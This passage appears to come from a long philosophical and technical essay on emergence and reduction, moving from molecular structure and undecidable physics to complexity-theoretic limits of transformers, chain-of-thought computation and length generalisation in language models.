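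The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that the sum of any two solutions is also a solution. Styrene and cubane both consist of eight carbon and eight hydrogen atoms, so if each has a wavefunction that solves the equation, the sum of the two solves it too, and nothing in the equation turns that sum into one or the other. But a chemist who examines a molecule finds either styrene or cubane. Physicists face the same puzzle about every measurement, so Franklin and Seifert argue that whatever resolves it in general will resolve it for molecules. Among the proposed solutions, collapse theories change the equation, de Broglie-Bohm theory adds particle positions to the wavefunction, and Everett's many-worlds theory allows every outcome to occur, each in its own branch of the universe. Under some of these theories, an isolated molecule may have no definite structure.

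Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, call this view too optimistic, because solving the measurement problem would be relevant to chemical structure but not enough to account for it. *Relational quantum mechanics, causal composition, and molecular structure* (2024) also objects that interactions shape molecules and that scientists generally lack detailed models of how. Franklin and Seifert themselves try to explain why the full Hamiltonian does not pick out the observed structure, but they leave open the separate question of what justifies chemists' approximations.

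The case for emergence looks weak for acetone and propionaldehyde. These isomers share a Hamiltonian, but it has many solutions, and the two molecules correspond very nearly to different ones, with acetone lower in energy by about 30 kilojoules per mole. This contradicts Scerri's claim that isomers have exactly the same calculated energies because they share a Hamiltonian. We can't tell from the equation alone which molecule is in a given bottle, but we also can't tell from Newton's laws where Mars is tonight without knowing an earlier position. Mirror-image molecules are a harder case because their energies are equal, and there the measurement problem seems to be the real difficulty.

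Researchers also put structure in by hand partly to save work. Describing how ten nuclei are arranged relative to one another takes 24 numbers, and trying ten values for each would require 10²⁴ calculations. For hydrogen, Heitler and London had only the distance R to vary, so they could look for the value that gave the lowest energy. The lanthanum compound shows that a well-designed search can find a structure nobody supplied. But Hendry is still right that nobody has derived the structure of a molecule as large as acetone from the full Hamiltonian, with the nuclei free to move.

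### Did quantum mechanics end emergentism?

Brian McLaughlin argued in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992) that Broad's movement had made no philosophical mistake. According to McLaughlin, the emergentists believed in forces that appear only when matter takes on certain configurations. McLaughlin thought this belief was coherent but false, and that people gave it up after quantum mechanics explained chemical bonds. His account became the standard history and had more than 900 citations by 2024.

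Hilbert and Sartenaer looked for anyone at the time who thought quantum mechanics had refuted emergentism, and report finding no one but plenty of people who thought the opposite. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler told a philosophy congress in 1926 that quantum theory was one of several signs that scientists were coming to recognise emergence. Bohr, whose model of the atom McLaughlin cites, held that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. The philosopher Herbert Feigl, whom McLaughlin also cites, was still calling the reduction of biology to quantum physics a "risky and speculative guess" in 1958.

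Hilbert and Sartenaer instead blame philosophical criticism, particularly from the logical empiricists, who wanted a single unified science and distrusted claims that no observation could check. Emergentists invited this criticism. Samuel Alexander, for example, wrote that investigators should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety" and that these qualities cannot be explained. The revival of emergentism in the 1960s and 1970s, as logical empiricism declined, also fits this account.

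This is good evidence about why philosophers lost interest, but much weaker evidence about whether the doctrine was true of chemistry, because a result in physics can refute a philosophical claim without physicists or philosophers noticing. One of the passages that Hilbert and Sartenaer dismiss is also slight evidence against them. In 1952 Ernest Nagel observed that quantum theory lets us treat a solid's response to heat as the sum of its parts' contributions, while classical theory does not. Nagel, a critic of emergentism, was using quantum mechanics much as McLaughlin describes, although he did not claim that it had ended the movement.

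Scerri raises a different objection to McLaughlin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that chemists already had a workable theory of bonds as shared pairs of electrons, which G. N. Lewis had proposed in 1916, and that quantum mechanics deepened this theory without replacing it.

### Nagel's two conditions

Nagel also gave the standard account of reducing an old theory to a new one, which has two conditions. Connectability requires premises that link any term found only in the old theory to terms in the new one. Derivability requires that the old theory's laws follow from the new theory's laws together with those premises.

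Suppose that a molecule of mass m bounces back and forth between two walls a distance L apart, at speed v. It hits a given wall every 2L/v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L. Adding up the effects of N molecules that move in all directions gives

PV = (2/3) × N × (average kinetic energy of a molecule)

where P is the pressure and V the volume. This follows from mechanics, but it contains no mention of temperature, so the gas law that chemists had found by experiment cannot yet follow from it. The missing premise is that the average kinetic energy equals (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Putting that in gives PV = NkT, which is the gas law.

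Chemistry meets these conditions less well. Terms such as "acid" and "bond" need linking premises too. Scerri grants that quantum calculations give fairly accurate energies for some atoms, but argues that the approximations often rely on experimental data and that chemists seldom calculate the size of the error independently. Others reply that Nagel never required such a strict derivation.

### Why more is different

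In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson, a physicist who studied solids, accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. But he argued that this does not mean anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the rest of science.

One of his examples was ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen tunnels through the base to the other side tens of billions of times a second. The molecule's true steady state is an equal superposition of the pyramid and its upside-down counterpart. Sugar molecules are much larger, and those that living things make all twist the same way and never flip. The laws are as symmetrical for sugar as for ammonia, but a flip would take so long that a chemist can treat the shape as permanent. In a crystal, which has vastly more atoms, the idea of a fixed arrangement becomes indispensable, even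 though the equation for its particles does not single one out.

Ammonia also bears on the dispute about molecular structure. Franklin and Seifert point out that predicting the tunnelling experimenters observe requires taking the symmetrical state seriously. So the symmetrical solutions are not just a sign that the theory has left something out.

### Predicting without tracking the parts

Anderson's claim might seem discouraging, but large collections of parts sometimes make prediction easier. When someone heats a liquid in a sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour above it more dense, until at a critical temperature Tc there is no difference between them. Just below that temperature, the difference in density is proportional to

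(Tc − T)^β

with β close to 0.326 for xenon, carbon dioxide and water alike. Moving from 1% below the critical temperature to 0.1% below it cuts the difference by a factor of about 2.1 in all of them. Certain magnets obey the same formula as they lose their magnetism, with magnetisation in place of density. Physicists call this agreement universality.

The explanation, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson worked out in the 1960s and 1970s, is that details drop out at larger and larger scales. The simplest model is a row of tiny magnets, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Let t be the average product of two neighbours' directions. For magnets two places apart, the average is t². Ignoring every second magnet therefore leaves a row of the same kind, with t² in place of t. If t starts at 0.9, repeating this gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. If it starts at 0.5, it gives 0.25, 0.06 and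 0.004. Both values approach 0, so the two rows look alike at large scales even though they started with quite different values of t.

A single row has no phase transition above absolute zero. But in three dimensions there is a critical temperature at which the description stays the same no matter how many times one regroups the parts. Near that temperature, most details of the forces between the parts fade with each regrouping, as the difference between the two rows did. The number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that becomes ordered remain, and these determine β. A physicist can therefore predict β for a fluid nobody has tested, using a model that looks nothing like its molecules.

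The critical temperature, however, depends on the particular molecules. It is 290 kelvin for xenon and 647 kelvin for water, and someone has to measure it or calculate it from the details of the molecules.

Such theories are called effective theories. They use a few large-scale quantities and predict well without tracking the parts. Krakauer and colleagues take the "different" in Anderson's slogan "more is different" to mean the set of variables that a good description uses. They argue that discussions of emergence in language models almost always miss this point.

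### Structure that comes from data

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In physics and chemistry, it comes from simple rules acting on many nearly identical parts, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Organisms, economies and language models also take in structure from a complicated environment, and adaptation can change each part individually. They call this "knowledge-in" emergence.

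The distinction affects what we can infer from a jump in a test score. A physicist heating a magnet changes one number, the temperature, whereas a developer scaling up a language model changes the size of the network, the text it learns from, or both, and the parts of that text depend on one another in many ways. Krakauer and colleagues also point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until its last piece is in place. If training has in effect programmed a network, its score could jump when the last piece of the program is added, without any reorganisation that would permit a simpler description.

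Krakauer and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims emergence to identify a small set of variables inside the network that explain or predict the behaviour without reference to individual weights. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although another study described what it had learned as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues also cite evidence against compact descriptions in general. Researchers at Anthropic found that a faithful account of a model's mechanisms seemed to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph, even in fairly simple contexts.

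This is a sensible standard for using the word "emergent", but it is stricter than forecasting requires, as Mendeleev's prediction of germanium shows. An effective theory would give forecasters an additional reason to trust predictions outside the range of past observations.

Such a theory is also possible for systems that learn from an environment. Krakauer and colleagues' examples of knowledge-in emergence include a kind of network that recalls a whole pattern when given part of it. John Hopfield described such a network in 1982. It stores patterns by strengthening the connections between units that tend to agree. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the physics of disordered magnets to show that n such units can hold about 0.138n random patterns before recall breaks down. We can therefore calculate that a network of 1,000 units holds about 138 patterns without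 examining its connection strengths.

But the calculation assumes that the patterns are as random as coin tosses, so that an average over all possible sets of patterns is a good guide to any one set. Text is not random, and a language model is useful because it has learned the regularities in text. The parts of a trained network, unlike argon atoms, are also not interchangeable. Swapping the weights 1 and −2 in the final step of the XOR network changes its outputs for inputs containing zero, one and two ones from 0, 1 and 0 to 0, −2 and −3.

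The comparison with isomers holds up better in one respect, since two networks can share an architecture and differ completely in what they do, much as acetone and propionaldehyde are different substances with the same Hamiltonian. In both cases the difference lies in an arrangement, of weights or of nuclei, that depends on history. But 24 numbers describe the arrangement of acetone's nuclei, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Dirac's complaint also applies differently to networks. A computer can easily carry out a network's equations for any one prompt, but we lack a short way to find out what they imply for all the others.

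Of a language model's quantities, loss most resembles pressure because it averages over an enormous number of small events, so it would not be surprising if it followed a simple curve. The point at which a model learns a particular task is more like a critical temperature. It may depend on details of the task and the training text that an average leaves out, and universality gives no reason to expect that the point found for one model will hold for another.

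## Can behaviour be fully determined and still need to be run to be known?

Known rules can determine everything a system will do, even when people can find out what it will do only by following the rules step by step. The philosopher Bedau (1997) named this "weak emergence" in *Weak Emergence*. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rules repeatedly until the property appears. Bedau counts simulation as a kind of derivation, so on his view Broad's archangel can derive everything such a system does, though he has to work through every step as we do, only faster.

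### The fate of five cells

Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

Some patterns are easy to work out. In a two-by-two block, each living cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell has more than two, so the block never changes. The R-pentomino has only one more cell. Here it is with its first step, where X marks a living cell:

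```
. X X        X X X
X X .   →    X . .
. X .        X X .
```

The central cell has four living neighbours and dies, two dead cells come alive, and the other four cells survive.

The only known way to tell whether the pattern will grow for ever is to keep running it. It throws out debris and gliders, which are five-cell patterns that move one cell diagonally every four steps. After 1,103 steps it settles down with 116 live cells, and everything except six departing gliders fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. From then on the simulation is unnecessary, because the debris only sits still or blinks and the gliders never hit anything. The number of live cells will still be 116 at step one million.

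Strictly, weak emergence requires that no shortcut exists, not just that nobody has found one. Bedau insists on this partly to answer critics who say the notion describes our knowledge rather than the world, an objection *Strengthening Weak Emergence* also discusses. But nobody has proved that the R-pentomino lacks a shortcut, and people have found shortcuts for other patterns. In 1984 Bill Gosper published an algorithm that stores the futures of blocks it has already worked out and can advance very regular patterns by billions of steps in moments. Bedau later allowed for degrees in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. Some properties can be derived by a shortcut in principle but need simulation in practice, and others would need an infinitely long simulation.

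### Computational irreducibility

Complicated behaviour can have a simple formula. Suppose each cell in a row takes as its next value the XOR of its two neighbours' values, and the row starts with a single 1. The successive rows form an intricate pattern of nested triangles, yet the number of 1s after t steps is 2ᵏ, where k is the number of 1s in t when written in binary. Since 1,000 in binary is 1111101000, which has six 1s, the number of 1s in the row at step 1,000 is 2⁶ = 64. We can calculate this without filling in the 999 rows before it.

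The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in 1985 that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no computation essentially simpler than their own can determine their behaviour. Bedau equates computational irreducibility with weak emergence.

Mathematical proofs support part of this idea. Conway showed that streams of gliders can carry signals and that other patterns can act as logic gates, so any computer can be built inside the Game of Life. Matthew Cook proved the same of Rule 110, which is a cellular automaton like Life but one-dimensional. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, we could use it to write another that takes a program's text, works out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite.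 Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction. Because Life can run any program, no algorithm can tell for every Life pattern whether it will ever settle down.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a computer given enough extra time can always solve more problems, so some problems have no fast method.

All these theorems concern what a single method can do across infinitely many cases. They do not show that any particular pattern lacks a shortcut. Wolfram's larger claim, that irreducibility is common wherever behaviour looks complicated, is a conjecture. It is plausible, given how seldom anyone finds a formula, but in 2019 he offered a prize for a proof that Rule 30, a very simple automaton, has no substantial shortcut.

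### Undecidable physics

Physicists have used the halting problem to show that even familiar bulk quantities can be underivable. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, set out to strengthen Anderson's case with a proof. They used the Ising lattice, a grid of tiny magnets that each have two states, 0 and 1, and interact only with their neighbours. The argument goes as follows:

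1. Design small blocks of magnets whose lowest-energy arrangement carries out a logical operation, so that the magnets on one edge fix those on the opposite edge.
2. Tile the lattice with these blocks so that each layer works out the next step of an automaton from the layer before. A magnetic field along the first row sets the starting pattern, and the lattice as a whole then records the automaton's entire history.
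3. Insert large "magnifier" blocks, in which every magnet is 1 or every magnet is 0 depending on the state of one cell. The magnetisation, which is the share of magnets in state 1, now depends almost entirely on the share of living cells over the whole history.
4. That share depends on what the encoded computer does. A general method for calculating magnetisation from the interactions would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such method.

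The proof needs an infinite lattice at its lowest energy. A finite lattice of N by N magnets has 2 to the power N² arrangements, and a computer could in principle check them all. Gu and colleagues accept this but reply that physicists understand real materials through concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly exist only in infinite systems. That is a fair point about explanation, but it doesn't make the magnetisation of an actual magnet impossible to calculate.

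Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved a comparable result for quantum systems in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015). The spectral gap is the difference between a system's lowest energy and its next lowest, and much of a material's behaviour at low temperature depends on whether a gap remains as the system grows without limit. They constructed a family of two-dimensional lattices, one for each whole number n. The lattice has a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal computer halts on input n, and no gap if it never halts. No algorithm can therefore determine from a description of the forces between neighbours whether a lattice in this family has a gap.

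Here too the idealisation is a lattice that grows without limit, since a computer can calculate the gap for any one size. But small lattices can be badly misleading. As some of these systems grow, their energy levels crowd together as if there were no gap, until a gap of 1 suddenly appears at a certain size. No algorithm can calculate that size in general. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that any method of extrapolating from finite sizes must fail in general. This means only that no method works for every conceivable system, and they describe their own models as "highly artificial", so the result does not rule out forecasting large language models from small ones.

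The effect may also be fragile. Johannes Bausch and colleagues extended it to one-dimensional chains in 2020, but *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small change to their construction removes the effect. The chain divides into segments, and forming a segment lowers its energy by an amount that shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. If every boundary between segments adds a little energy, the increase outweighs the reduction for all segments beyond a certain length, so checking chains up to that length settles whether there is a spectral gap. It is unclear whether a similarly simple change would disrupt the two-dimensional version.

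It may be possible to learn something about a quantity even when it is uncomputable. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) gives an algorithm whose upper bounds converge to the spectral gap of an infinite material, and proves that no algorithm can do the same with lower bounds. The halting problem has the same asymmetry, because running a program can show that it stops but can never show that it will run forever.

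### Why a network is different

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 seems to pose a more direct problem for predictions about language models. It covers any question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program. Gu and colleagues give the example of whether a program squares its input, and "can this program do arithmetic?" looks like much the same kind of question.

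But the theorem does not directly apply to a fixed network with bounded input. Its proof relies on programs that might run for ever. A transformer takes in a limited amount of text, performs a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, and stops at some maximum length. A finite table therefore contains the answer to every question about its outputs. Rice's theorem also rules out only a method that works for all programs, whereas a developer wants to know about one. (If the model can run other programs with unlimited storage, the combined system is a general-purpose computer, and the theorem does apply to systems of that kind.)

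But nobody could ever fill in that table. There are more possible prompts of 26 pieces of text, or roughly twenty English words, than bits of information that all the matter in the observable universe has processed since the big bang. In *The problem of what exists*, Davies puts the number of bits at no more than about 10¹²⁰.

The amount of computation a simulation needs also depends on whether it starts from the trained weights or from the training recipe. Running GPT-3 takes roughly two operations per weight, or 350 billion in total, for each token (a word or part of a word). Repeating its training would take nearly a trillion times as many.

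### Hard in the worst case

A developer who wants a guarantee can try to prove it from the weights instead of filling in the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) considered whether any input within given limits makes a network of relu units produce an output within given limits, such as a dangerous one. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed input is quick to check, but a method that always solved the problem quickly would also quickly solve every other problem in a huge class. That class includes satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together.

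The proof works because relu units can express such conditions. Take "A or B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let s be A + B + C. Then

1 − relu(1 − s)

is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. For "not A", use 1 − A. A network can have one such unit for each of m conditions and add up the results. Asking whether the total can reach m is then the same as asking whether all the conditions can hold at once. The full proof adds units that rule out inputs between 0 and 1.

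So unless satisfiability has a fast general solution, no method can quickly verify every relu network. We can infer little from this about the networks people actually train. A network with 300 relu units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units that are on and off, or about 2·10⁹⁰, and no verifier could go through them all. *Reluplex* avoids most of that work by treating the network as a set of linear equations. It lets some units break the relu rule temporarily, then repairs them, and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases only if it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) observes that this splitting is often unnecessary, which makes the method efficient in practice. Katz and colleagues used *Reluplex* to prove properties of prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 units, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle, but far fewer than the millions in a large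 language model.

The theorem also concerns whether even one input of a certain kind exists, while an ability is an average over many inputs. That average can be easy to estimate by running the model. The success rate on 10,000 randomly drawn prompts will usually be within one percentage point of the true rate, however many prompts are possible. Deriving the exact rate can be very hard. It is at least as hard as the problem Katz and colleagues studied, because a rate of exactly zero means that no successful input exists.

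### Havlík's argument from sensitivity

The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a network's abilities cannot be derived even though the network is deterministic. He starts from the nonlinear functions in the network's units, which he says allow networks to learn complicated patterns but also make them extremely sensitive to small changes. His argument doesn't depend on abilities appearing suddenly or only in large models.

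Havlík's most striking evidence comes from an experiment by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen (2021), which found that changing a single weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training can have the same effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. He compares this to the weather, which also follows deterministic laws but magnifies tiny differences. He concludes that the abilities of the whole network can't be derived analytically from the behaviour of individual neurons, or the reverse. He borrows Bedau's idea of properties that can be derived only by simulation, but prefers the word "realisation" for networks, because people discover what abilities training will produce only by producing them.

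Nonlinearity alone cannot support this conclusion, as we saw with the two-unit XOR network. The row of XOR cells is also nonlinear in ordinary arithmetic, yet it has a formula.

Sensitivity is a better reason, but it shows only that nobody can work out the final weights of one training run from slightly inaccurate starting weights. The abilities may vary less than the weights do. A standard example from chaos theory shows that long-run statistics can be predictable even when individual values are not. The example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If two starting values differ by 10⁻¹⁰, the difference roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about 33 steps the two sequences are unrelated. Yet from almost any starting value, the long-run average is 1/2, and a third of the values are above 3/4. Mathematicians can derive both facts from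 the formula without running it.

### Chaotic details and steady averages

Molecules in a gas collide chaotically, but the temperature of a gas with many molecules barely fluctuates. Rizi (2025) notes in *What is emergence, after all?* that the relative fluctuation is about 1/√N for N molecules, which is 10% for a hundred molecules and about one part in a hundred billion for 10²².

The experiment that Havlík cites points the same way. Summers and Dinneen mostly trained small image classifiers. A tiny change to one weight altered the results as much as a new random start did. Pairs of networks from different runs disagreed on roughly a tenth of the images, but their overall accuracies typically differed by a fraction of a percentage point.

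In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas relating loss to scale with the gas laws. Havlík replies that physicists still dispute whether anyone has truly derived thermodynamics from the motions of molecules, since the supposed derivations rely on large-scale observations. Even if he is right, engineers could use the gas laws before anyone had derived them. His reply defends the claim that abilities can't be derived from neurons, but it doesn't settle whether they can be predicted in some other way.

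Research on the Game of Life supports distinguishing these claims. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple models of Life's large-scale averages predict well once fitted to simulations, while a model built up from the rule for individual cells fails badly. Bedau describes a variant of Life in which a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. Almost any starting pattern spreads into a disorderly mass. Predicting the exact arrangement requires simulation, but anyone who has watched a few runs can say roughly what the next will look like. These regularities are useful for forecasting, but people learn them by running the system rather than by deriving them from its parts.

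Some averages are unpredictable, however, including the magnetisation that Gu and colleagues proved undecidable. They designed their lattice so that the outcome of a single computation affects a large share of the magnets, whereas no single molecule has much influence on the temperature of a gas. A network's overall score may be more like the gas's temperature, while some of its individual abilities may be more like the lattice's magnetisation.

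An experiment by Tom McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggests that a model's behaviour can be fully determined and still have to be found by testing. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But some had not learned that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and scores on questions of that kind ranged from 0% to 66%.

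## What does architecture settle before training?

The 100 copies of BERT had the same architecture, so nobody could have predicted from the architecture alone which would get the doctor and lawyer example wrong. But some questions about a network have the same answer whatever its weights are, and theorists can answer those before anyone trains it.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. These lists then go through a fixed number of layers, each with two parts.

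The first part, attention, carries information between positions. The layer computes three more lists at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position 9, it compares the query there with the keys at positions 1 to 9 and gets a score for each. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so that higher scores get larger weights. It then uses these weights to average the nine values and adds the result to the list at position 9. The second part is a small network of relu units, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

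A layer updates all positions at once, so developers can spread the work over many processors and train on enormous amounts of text. For the same reason, a long input gets no more sequential steps than a short one. A model with 100 layers runs 100 steps in sequence whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

### Shallow circuits

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem about circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed for inputs of any length and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

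One problem in TC0 is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A first layer of gates checks whether the string has at least one 1, at least two 1s, and so on. Later layers combine these results to check whether the count is exactly 1, 3, 5 or any other odd number. Longer strings need more gates but no more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass, whatever its weights. They assumed a fixed number of layers and numbers whose bit length grows only logarithmically with input length, which is enough to point to any position in the input. Real models usually store numbers in 16 or 32 bits, however long the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a constant number of bits, with rounding after every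 addition, confines a transformer to a smaller class that doesn't contain parity. Both results concern sufficiently long inputs, and neither rules out a model that solves every case up to some length.

### Five balls and a long list of swaps

Suppose that five balls lie in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them.

| Swap the balls in places | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
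| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

After three swaps, ball E is in place 3. A person following along would update the order once per swap, so a thousand swaps would take a thousand sequential steps. With enough helpers working in parallel, it would take only ten rounds. Two consecutive swaps amount to one rearrangement, so the helpers can merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, until a single rearrangement is left. But doubling the number of swaps adds a round, and a transformer's number of layers does not increase with the length of its input.

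A cleverer method could solve the five-ball problem in the same number of rounds for every length only if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 were the same. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 circuits that solved it could therefore solve every problem in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal describe can solve the problem at every length in one pass, whatever its weights. The argument doesn't apply to four balls, because their rearrangements break down into stages in which order doesn't matter, and TC0 circuits can handle those.

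Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found the same problem in less artificial settings: evaluating Python code, stories about people trading coins, and chess games that give each move only as a starting and a finishing square. They also showed that two newer architectures, S4 and Mamba, have the same limit, although their designers had meant them to keep track of a changing state. They predicted this from design alone, and experimental results matched the prediction. Small transformers, S4 and Mamba models all needed more layers as the sequences of rearrangements got longer. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, needed only one layer for any length.

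However, the transformers also needed more layers on a problem that is in TC0. Either transformers cannot express everything in TC0, or training failed to find the solution.

The limit is also less strict than it sounds. If each round of merging took four layers, an 80-layer model could do 20 rounds, enough for a million swaps.

### Writing the steps down

The theorem covers a single pass, but a language model normally makes many, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. If a model writes out the order of the balls after every swap, it only has to find the latest order and the next swap and combine them. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that a transformer with one or two layers is enough. Li and colleagues explain that writing a result back into the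 input resets that result's depth to 0, so a later pass can use all its layers to build on it.

They tested this by training small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the networks had to answer immediately, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Networks that wrote out the partial results solved the task. The written steps might have helped only by providing more information during training, so the researchers also trained networks to output the same partial results without reading them back. Those networks did not solve the task well, which suggests that the improvement came from the additional computation.

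The number of steps matters too, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out for a slightly idealised transformer:

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Little more, as far as anyone knows |
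| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Any task that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the five balls |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000, for n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The claim that transformers can't track a changing state is true, if at all, only of models that must answer immediately. If a model can write out enough intermediate steps first, it is limited instead by how much computation someone is willing to pay for. Some architectures avoid the state-tracking limit without writing anything, by running the same layers repeatedly before they answer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes this as another way to add steps.

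### What training finds

A transformer may be able to express a solution that training doesn't find. For example, in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that computes parity for strings of any length, but transformers trained on short strings typically fail on longer ones.

The relu units from the XOR network suggest why. An obvious method is to count the ones, call the count s, and apply a function that alternates between 0 and 1:

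relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1) + 2·relu(s − 2) − 2·relu(s − 3) + …

The network needs another unit each time the largest possible count goes up by one. A network trained on strings of up to 20 digits needs 20 units, and nothing in its training would lead it to form a 21st.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a general rule for which tasks a transformer can still do when inputs are longer than those it was trained on. They started from RASP, a programming language that mimics a transformer and has no loops, and restricted it further to make RASP-L, which forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one layer. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training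 examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

To test this, they chose four tasks they could write short programs for and three they could not. They trained transformers from scratch on examples of random length up to a maximum, then tested them on longer ones. They counted an answer as correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Short program? | Performance on longer inputs |
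|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to length 60, nearly perfect at 150 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained up to length 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Trained up to length 35, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string with repeated symbols | No | Failed |
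| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

Seven tasks are not many, and researchers already knew that addition and parity were difficult. Changing the tasks gave more convincing evidence. Zhou and colleagues had the model compute parity by writing, after each 1, whether the count so far was odd or even. This version has a short program, and most models trained on strings of more than 35 digits got 50-digit strings right. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, they devised written steps that look natural to a person but have no short program, and these steps made performance worse. A rule that only summarised known results would probably not have predicted both outcomes.

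The conjecture is hard to apply in practice because failing to think of a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also disputes the conjecture's reasoning about training. Large networks with random starting weights mix many computations together, so a task may be hard to learn even if a short program can solve it.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced part of the conjecture with a theorem. They imagined a training procedure that chooses, from all transformers that are correct on inputs up to half the maximum length, one close to the simplest by a particular measure. For tasks in a precisely defined class, the chosen transformer is also correct at the full length, once the training inputs are long enough. Real training doesn't search this way, and the prediction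 that length generalization will fail on tasks outside the class rests partly on experiments.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate how long training examples must be for a transformer to generalize to longer inputs, even for transformers equivalent to two-layer programs. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a formula gives a sufficient length, but that length can grow exponentially. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends the fixed-precision result to the number of training examples as well as their length, but leaves out position information and the actual course of training.

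This theory concerns networks that learn one task from scratch. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also holds for language models already trained on huge amounts of text, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The theory implies that finding the symbol to the left of a given symbol should be as easy as finding the one to its right. Every model was better at finding the one to the right, presumably because predicting text trains this ability more. Further training on the task removed the difference where the theory guaranteed generalisation.

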